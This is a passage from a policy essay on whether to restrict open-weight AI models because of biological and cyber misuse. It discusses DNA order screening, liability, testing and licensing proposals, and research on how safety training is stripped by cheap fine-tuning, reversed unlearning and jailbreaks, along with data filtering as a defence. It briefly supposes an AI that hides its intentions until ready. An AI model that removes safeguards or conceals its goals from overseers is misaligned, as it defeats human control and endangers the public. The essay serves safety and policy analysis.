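The remaining part consists of defences downstream of the model, such as the email scanners. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They acknowledge that downstream defences cost the rest of society a great deal. They think developers have a moral duty to pay part of that cost, but know of no legal tool that would make developers do so. They call the question of who is responsible for misuse "extremely messy".

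### Screening orders for DNA

Checking orders for synthetic DNA is the downstream defence that matters most to the argument about catastrophe. Biology labs routinely order DNA online by sending a company a sequence of genetic letters, called nucleotides. The company then makes the molecule and ships it. Some labs make their own DNA with benchtop machines.

According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks whether the customer looks suspicious, then fills, delays or rejects the order. AI may help someone design a pathogen, but the pathogen still has to be physically made, and relatively few companies can do that. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

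Many of the large companies already screen orders voluntarily, but researchers have found gaps in the screening. An October 2025 study in *Science*, described in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. A later study led by Ben-Gurion University, reported in Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, found that software that examines the pieces of an order one at a time can miss a danger that shows only in the order as a whole. The team's own algorithm, which examines the whole order, caught every disguised sequence in the test data with no false alarms, though real orders will probably be harder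 to sort.

Both studies found a weakness and led to a repair, which is roughly how computer security works. But relying on such repairs means screening needs constant upkeep. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening. They think new ways of assembling DNA have made the present checks insufficient on their own, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless companies patch them. They are optimistic about the fixes but acknowledge that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped.

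The law has only begun to address DNA synthesis screening. The Biden administration's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

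The new policy is much stricter than the old one. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by NIST, the government's standards agency. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

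The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal research money. A private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, collects reactions from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought the minimum length still left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers benchtop machines only if they are newly sold, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time.

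Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address the private market. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would require companies to screen orders and customers, with civil penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Britain was considering a law in August but had issued only guidance, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

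American rules can't reach every supplier. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk, which warns that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies may adopt American standards to win American customers.

### A chatbot that gives bad medical advice

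A company sells pharmacies a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. It runs on an open-weight model that the company downloaded and fine-tuned. The chatbot tells a woman that she can safely take two drugs together, and she ends up in hospital.

Under the rules Ng wants, before selling the chatbot, the company had to satisfy the regulator that it was safe enough for its purpose, and avoid making exaggerated claims about it. While the chatbot was in use, the pharmacy had its ordinary duty of care to its customers. Now that the woman is ill, she can claim compensation from the company, and the regulator can take the product off the market. The rules work because people can identify and find the company, and it stands to lose money.

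Under Ng's scheme, the model's developer owes the woman nothing. This is the weakest part of his answer, as his own motor analogy shows. It would be unfair to blame a motor manufacturer because somebody put the motor in a bomb, but people do blame the manufacturer if the motor catches fire. If the model was badly wrong about drugs before the company got it, the fault looks more like a motor catching fire than one being misused. Narayanan and Kapoor put overreliance on flawed medical advice outside the scope of their argument and agree that it makes sense to study the models themselves to understand it. A developer who gave the model away with clear warnings could still fairly reply that the company chose to use it in a pharmacy.

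### A person who wants a pathogen

The second person has no company and no customers. He wants to make people ill and hopes that AI will help him.

If someone asks a closed model for help developing a biological weapon, its developer can detect and block him, but rules of the kind Ng proposes would not require it to. The monitoring standard that Narayanan and Kapoor want for hosts would cover some of this gap. But if he downloads a model and runs it at home, he is the host, and nobody else has any duty. He may already have broken the law, because developing a biological weapon is a crime in the United States and many other countries even if nobody uses it, but the police have no reason to know about him.

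The first outsider who might stop him is a supplier. If he orders DNA from an American company, the company may well check the order, but as of November 2026 the new federal policy doesn't require it to, because he has no federal grant. That will still be true when the policy takes full effect in October 2027. If the company doesn't check, the next person with a duty to act may be a doctor who notices an unusual illness, and then a prosecutor.

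The pharmacy company had duties before anyone could be hurt. In this case, the earliest duty that could protect anyone falls on a business that has nothing to do with AI, and as of late 2026 it is largely voluntary.

### Whether penalties come too late

Critics of the application-only approach object that a person planning mass harm will not apply for a licence or be deterred by a lawsuit, so rules for licensed products won't stop him. Gomes, who opposes restrictions on open models, accepts that liability gives commercial companies an incentive to behave but leaves non-commercial misuse "unaddressed". Criminal penalties may not deter someone who expects to die, and no court can compensate the victims of an epidemic. Most laws can tolerate some failures because they punish offenders and deter others. ChinaTalk points out that a biological safeguard can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still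 fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap.

Ng and others reply that turning a plan into a weapon takes difficult physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker must obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory without infecting himself, and find a way to spread the pathogen. They think the relevant information is already on the internet. Ng told the senators that ChatGPT gives sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, such as finding a good coach, but that winning one remains very hard. He said most of the biologists he had consulted thought making a bioweapon would also remain very hard, even with AI. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would start producing cheap new cures before a lone attacker could produce a new disease.

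This reply justifies guarding the physical steps, which Ng supports when he calls for "reasonable regulations to choke off paths to this outcome". Screening is one such rule, and Monrad and colleagues want others for contract laboratories, automated labs and suppliers of live pathogens. But institutions are still patchy. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents have no standard procedure for identifying suspicious biological samples, and that unlicensed labs have operated until someone found them by accident.

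A better model may also lower the physical barriers. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the RAND Corporation analysed transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which language models did not help novices with laboratory work. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave wrong advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the novices' only obstacle. Developers can correct wrong advice in the next model much faster than a novice can gain years of practice. This also makes Ng's early warning less reassuring, because a drug company's success would show that the capability exists but not that anyone had built defences against it.

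### The case for both kinds of rule

Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it or the setting where people use it. Cullen therefore finds blanket statements excluding either kind unhelpful. A fix in the model can protect every product that uses it, but only the company running a product, such as a pharmacy, knows who its customers are.

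Gomes reaches a similar conclusion by matching the main threats from open-weight models to the hardware, software, institutional and legal measures that might reduce each one. No single kind of measure deals with them all. The political debate has also moved some way in this direction. In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for mandatory DNA screening. According to ChinaTalk, the signatories included people from both the left and the right. Amodei also called for mandatory testing of frontier models that month, so he evidently doesn't think screening makes testing unnecessary.

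Supporters of application-level rules can accept DNA screening without conceding anything, because it puts almost no burden on people who build models. They find model-level duties harder to accept. With an open-weight model, such duties could hinder someone seeking a pathogen only if they led the developer to withhold the weights. That person would then have to use a service whose owner can see their questions, or settle for a weaker model.

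## The argument that open release fails against catastrophic misuse

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in February 2024 that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops, as Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*. He had given up on slowing AI research because too much money was pushing it forward, and urged regulators to close off the large language models instead. Six months later he called the release of weights "crazy". Buntz (2024) explains in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* that training a large model can cost more than $100 million, which hardly any criminal gang could afford, but a gang that downloads the weights only has to fine-tune them.

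Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei all worry about a person who wants to do great harm and runs a model privately, beyond the reach of application-level rules. None of them sets the argument out formally, but their versions can be combined into one with four premises.

1. An AI model can reach a dangerous capability. Bengio said in January 2026, according to Business Today (2026), that the technology that designs new medicines could also design new pathogens. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, imagines a model working like technical support, guiding someone of average ability through a process that lasts weeks or months and helping when a step goes wrong. He thought models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help a science graduate with no biology degree through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Bengio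 and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

2. Once the weights are public, nobody can monitor or withdraw the model. Seger and colleagues write that open release has no "undo" function. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), concedes that people can trick closed models too. But he argues that attackers find weaknesses in an open model more easily, and that its developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. They can also fine-tune the safety training away. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that most ideas about AI policy assume a few companies running models on their own machines, where they can check who the customers are and block them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that releasing the weights of a model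 as strong as China's Kimi K3 would completely change this.

3. A few malicious users are enough. Amodei argues that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do it rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a career to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to release one lacks the skill. There have been exceptions. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but even its members could not make or obtain a contagious agent. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability. He admits that the motive may be extremely rare, but writes that "it only has to materialize once".

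4. No regulated product stands between that user and the harm. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no customers to protect and no licence to lose. A DNA supplier might still refuse an order, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. He supports compulsory screening, but only as an addition to safeguards on AI.

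If all four premises are true, the last good opportunity to prevent an attack with a dangerous open model comes before the developer publishes the weights. The argument doesn't apply to harmless models. In a 2024 essay, Bengio accepted that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, because academics could study models that did not yet seem capable of catastrophe. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that his own research group used open models and that open release helped to share power. But in the 2024 essay he had also asked whether anyone should publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and thought that people who would refuse should hesitate to publish the weights of a very powerful AI. He wanted democratically chosen governments, not chief executives, to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

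### How small chances add up

Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the danger becomes serious when "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". Although he gives no calculation, an example with invented figures can show how the risk accumulates.

Suppose that 10,000 people are hostile enough to consider mass murder, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance in any year of both trying and succeeding. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds in a given year is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent.

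Now suppose a better model raises each person's chance tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. Any one of these people would still almost certainly never succeed. But the chance that nobody succeeds is now 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

Ten years at the original rate also add up to about 63 per cent. The inability to withdraw an open model matters most here, because the model stays available every year, whereas the developer of a closed model can reduce the danger after noticing a problem.

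Critics can attack each of the three assumptions on which the result depends. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, asks readers to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind such seemingly precise claims. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, and they expect new risks to look much more like old ones than people admit.

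The calculation assumes that the 10,000 people's chances are independent, but they all use the same model. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that otherwise nobody succeeds. Each person's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000, yet the chance of at least one attack falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. But if the model does work, about ten attacks would succeed in the year. Attacks may also affect one another, since a first success could inspire imitators or provoke a government crackdown.

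The calculation also assumes that some people will attempt an attack. Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that they may not, and that he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and months of careful work may demand more patience than a disturbed person has. If nobody tries, a tenfold gain in skill makes no difference. Amodei considers these deterrents "very flimsy protection" because motives change and ideological terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, can be very patient.

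The tenfold rise also depends on the assumption that attackers are held back by a lack of skill that a model can supply. Andrew Ng and others think the physical work would remain very hard even with AI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the invented example, a tripling would raise the yearly chance from about 10 to about 26 per cent, provided the gains carried over to a complete attack, which sceptics doubt. Even then, the rise would count against open release only to the extent that people could not have got the same help from closed models or existing tools.

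### Licences, stages and tests

Licensing is the strictest remedy short of a ban. A developer would need a government's permission to build or publish a model above some level of capability. Seger and colleagues list licensing, along with fines and liability, among the ways a government could enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. They also want any risk assessment to consider what others could do with the model after fine-tuning it, because testing only the original model would not show this.

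Licensing is also the remedy most open to Jeremy Howard's objection that whoever controls the licences controls the technology. Bengio would answer it by changing how the companies are run. He wants their boards to include people from outside the industry. He also wants the companies to be more open about what their models can do, and to let trusted researchers study the code under technical controls that stop the researchers from taking it away. These measures would give outsiders some oversight of the companies, but outsiders still wouldn't have a model of their own.

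Staged release lets a model become more open over time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context, instead of treating openness as a goal in itself. The post *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes barring developers from publishing a system until they have worked out and disclosed the threats it would enable. It rejects a permanent ban as naive, since the weights of GPT-5 would hardly be a catastrophic risk in a distant future with far more advanced and well-behaved AI.

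By 2026 the leading closed developers were asking for tests before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. According to Clark, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the law could make this compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted independent assessment and "evaluation gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

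### Anthropic's position in July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Much of the industry signed an open letter against restrictions, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rivals in closed models, signed after initially holding back, and that Anthropic's absence led to more accusations of self-interest, including from David Sacks.

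Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and praised harmless open models. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He also wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

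He ranked misuse second to the risk that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That risk doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. He asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one). Khawam (2026) agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

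To guard against misuse, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. The tests would look for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, where a model might pursue goals its makers did not intend. He thought testing should be used to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. But he doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily help people develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more. He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

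This is much narrower than the ban his critics accused him of wanting. But if the best open models failed the tests, the effect could be nearly the same as a ban on them. Astral Codex Ten notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, so Amodei's praise for harmless models may soon apply only to weaker ones. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the outcome, because it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Its staff have not always been as careful as Amodei to leave the question to testing. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international business, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

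*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an assessment by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports basing the tests on capability and exempting small developers, but argues that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. It also argues that withholding weights only delays attackers, because capable ones can train their own model or steal one. This is a good objection if the threat is a hostile state. It is weaker against the argument from many small chances, which mostly concerns people who could do neither. A few years' delay might stop them while defences improve.

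In October 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Outside evaluators would review these companies and their models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable"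 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

The requirement that the risk be imminent works better for closed models than for open ones, because a judge can halt a closed model when the danger becomes clear. An order against an open model has to come before release, when any attack the model might enable could still be years away.

### Whether restrictions can wait

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks open weights probably can't last, but argued in August 2026 against spending effort on restricting them now. He believes governments are very reluctant to prepare for disasters but quick to react to them, so people who worry about AI should demand early action only where the first small disaster would come too late for a reaction to help.

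He expects smaller attacks to warn governments before a catastrophe. If criminals use open models for hacking, they may do billions of dollars of damage, but governments will act long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism scares him more, though he is reassured that most bioterrorists are bad at it. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have hurt one person will hurt two. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything.

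Alexander grants a strong counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone attempts an attack once every ten years on average, and that AI takes two years to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase. The chance of even one attempt in between, which would serve as a warning, is then about 18 per cent. With five attempts a year, a warning is almost certain. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

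His argument holds even though nobody can recall an open model, but only if the warning comes early. A ban after the two-person anthrax attack would leave a mildly dangerous model in circulation but prevent the release of much worse ones, at least in countries that enforced the ban. If the first attack used a model that was already very dangerous, the ban would be too late. A wave of hacking also might not persuade governments to restrict models because of biological risks.

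Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof leaves people unprotected. Amodei had wanted to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones as the evidence grew, although in January he thought the time for a specific law on biological weapons might be close. Supporters of openness have their own reason not to wait. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that one major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, and recommends stronger safeguards, a more resilient society and clear thresholds for release before that happens.

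Alexander would not wait for a small first attack where the danger is an AI that turns against people. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, as any intelligent enemy would, so there might be no small attack to alert anyone. This could happen without human malice, though malice could contribute. Bengio points out that someone who wanted humanity gone could simply instruct a powerful model to pursue that goal. He also argued in his 2024 essay that an AI set on killing everyone would not fear catching the disease it spread, as a human attacker would. But Alexander thinks open release matters less here than it does for misuse. The best closed models are months ahead, so if their developers had learned to control them, they could use those models to warn people and help prepare defences before an open model became as capable.

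## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all assume that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer protect people from it. The published weights don't include the developer's filters and monitoring, but they do include any safeguards trained into the model. If those trained-in safeguards were hard to remove, the argument for restricting release would be much weaker.

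### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better version and hoped that people would switch.

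A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can turn them off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still recommends supplying them, because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give companies a starting point for their own protections. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose GLM-5.3 Anthropic had called a major cyberattack risk. So a leading open-weight developer accepts that after release it can no longer see how people use a model, trace abuse to its source or fix a fault everywhere at once.

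Safeguards can also weaken by accident. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on common, harmless data has weakened models' safety training. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The original developer would not know, and the bank might not either unless it repeated the safety tests.

### What hosts and cloud companies can still do

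The companies that store and run models have some control over them after release. Hosting sites can delete models that people have modified for harmful purposes, but many remain available. The opinion piece in Transformer reported in September 2025 that Hugging Face carried thousands of model versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss within weeks of its release. People also often upload modified copies without the original licence's ban on harmful uses.

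Cloud companies have a different kind of influence, because the largest open models need far more computing power than a home user owns. Most people who want to run or retrain one have to rent machines from a company that could check who they are. Tse and colleagues think this barrier concentrates the danger from the most capable open models among well-resourced groups. But they also explain that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users can download a model they could not have altered themselves.

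The barrier also gets lower each year. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes proposes building checks into chips to log training runs and limit unapproved ones. This would take years, since the chips already in use would have to be replaced or covered some other way. Removing safeguards also takes so little computing that any limit on training runs would have to be very low to catch it.

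### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers train a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text in a collection of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). A much shorter later stage teaches it to answer helpfully and to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it.

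In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. By 2025, removing safeguards took a few dozen training examples and only minutes, according to UK AI Security Institute findings reported by Gomes. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that developers had begun to use techniques meant to resist tampering, but that people could still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. They also wrote that researchers find it hard to measure how well any safeguard would withstand a real attacker. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, so the concern is the few who have both.

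Developers have also tried to delete dangerous knowledge from models after pretraining, which researchers call "unlearning". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus, report that the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Tse and colleagues explain that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. They also cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more dangerous ability an attacker gains by removing its safeguards.

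### Leaving the knowledge out

If late training can't remove dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and some on the same collection without most of its material on dangerous biology. Then they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

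The team started from 24,453 documents on biology that could have weapons uses, and had another AI model list their important terms. Their filter flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent of those in a smaller final stage that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and let harmless ones back in, so the filter removed only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. The second program used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

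The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. They didn't test whether the models could help to make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on these questions, against 25 per cent for guessing at random. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test that didn't show the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

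The team tested tamper resistance by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had excluded and measuring how much knowledge came back. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and the team reported that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still knew no more about dangerous biology than before.

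O'Brien and colleagues admit that a tenfold gain is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little extra money. They think the real obstacle may be finding good text to train on. The documents and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

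If they are right, filtering works best against the person Amodei worries about most, the disturbed loner without a biologist's training. Someone who could write good teaching material on making a pathogen would already know much of what the model could teach. A state weapons programme or a team of trained biologists would have a better chance of restoring the knowledge. If such a group published its version, the filter would not stop the loner from downloading it.

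Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions the team wrote, each supplied with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. An AI agent that can search the web could look up a lot of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. This seems fair when someone needs a single fact, but less so when the model can read 50 papers and explain how they fit together.

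A late-stage safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, helped with this weakness. The two methods together gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The team also tried teaching the models false biology to make the truth harder to learn, but this didn't work and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

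The models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as the larger gpt-oss, and they weren't competitive even with other models of their size. It is uncertain whether a much larger model could work out the missing knowledge from the harmless text that remains. Casper and colleagues, who note that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, suspect that the results depend a lot on how a developer filters the data. This is hard to check because companies rarely say how much data they removed or how they tested the result.

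Later experiments are encouraging but also small. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed a subject during pretraining. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. Their model had only a billion weights, and they used ordinary medical text as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on specialised biology models, which developers usually release openly. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

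*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not come only from the missing information, so it might not hold against a different kind of attack.

The Singapore Consensus describes data filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It and the *International AI Safety Report* both rely on the tenfold figure from *Deep Ignorance*. Stephen Casper co-led that experiment and helped write both documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Filtering may well be the best method available, but the main evidence for it comes from a single set of small models.

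### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Advanced virology is an example. A model can write good letters, summarise contracts and answer most school biology questions without being trained on texts about how a virus becomes more infectious.

Filtering training data seems to do much less to prevent general tendencies, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, because these don't require specialised facts. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to trick than models trained with it, possibly because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

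Hacking is harder to filter out of training data because finding and repairing a flaw in software takes largely the same skills as finding and exploiting one. A filter that removed every document about common security mistakes would also remove the advice on avoiding them, and the model would probably write less secure programs. Developers also have a strong commercial reason not to try, since customers pay for models that are good at coding, as Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 update. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills at all without damaging defensive ones.

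Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the best-tested remedy, and it addresses biological misuse, the danger that could kill the most people. But it offers little protection against AI-assisted hacking, which criminals and state-linked groups already practise. Even for biology, it works only if the developer chooses to filter before training begins. If one leading company skipped this step and released its model's weights, everyone could have an unfiltered model.

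### How much better closed models do

Defenders of open models reply that closed ones aren't secure either, and they have plenty of evidence. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

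The reply is strongest against companies that treat trained-in refusals as real protection, because a refusal that a clever prompt can get around is a weak safeguard wherever the model runs. But the success rate of attacks on closed systems has slowly fallen, and the Singapore Consensus finds that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. Someone who wants weeks of help with a pathogen from a closed model has to get past its safeguards repeatedly, on an account that the company can monitor and close. With an open model, the attacker only has to remove the safeguards once, or download a version from which someone else has removed them.

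Gomes argues that a law against publishing weights would not address the main problem, which is that fine-tuning can undo safety training in both open and closed models. Companies that sell closed models often let customers fine-tune them, and researchers showed that this could undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They found the same weakness in the open Llama 2.

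The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Fine-tuning services do need their own rules, because a law that covered only downloads would miss them. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the examples a customer submits, test the altered model, keep its filters switched on around it, and stop offering the service altogether. If it doesn't check what customers do with the service, it loses much of the advantage of keeping its model closed.

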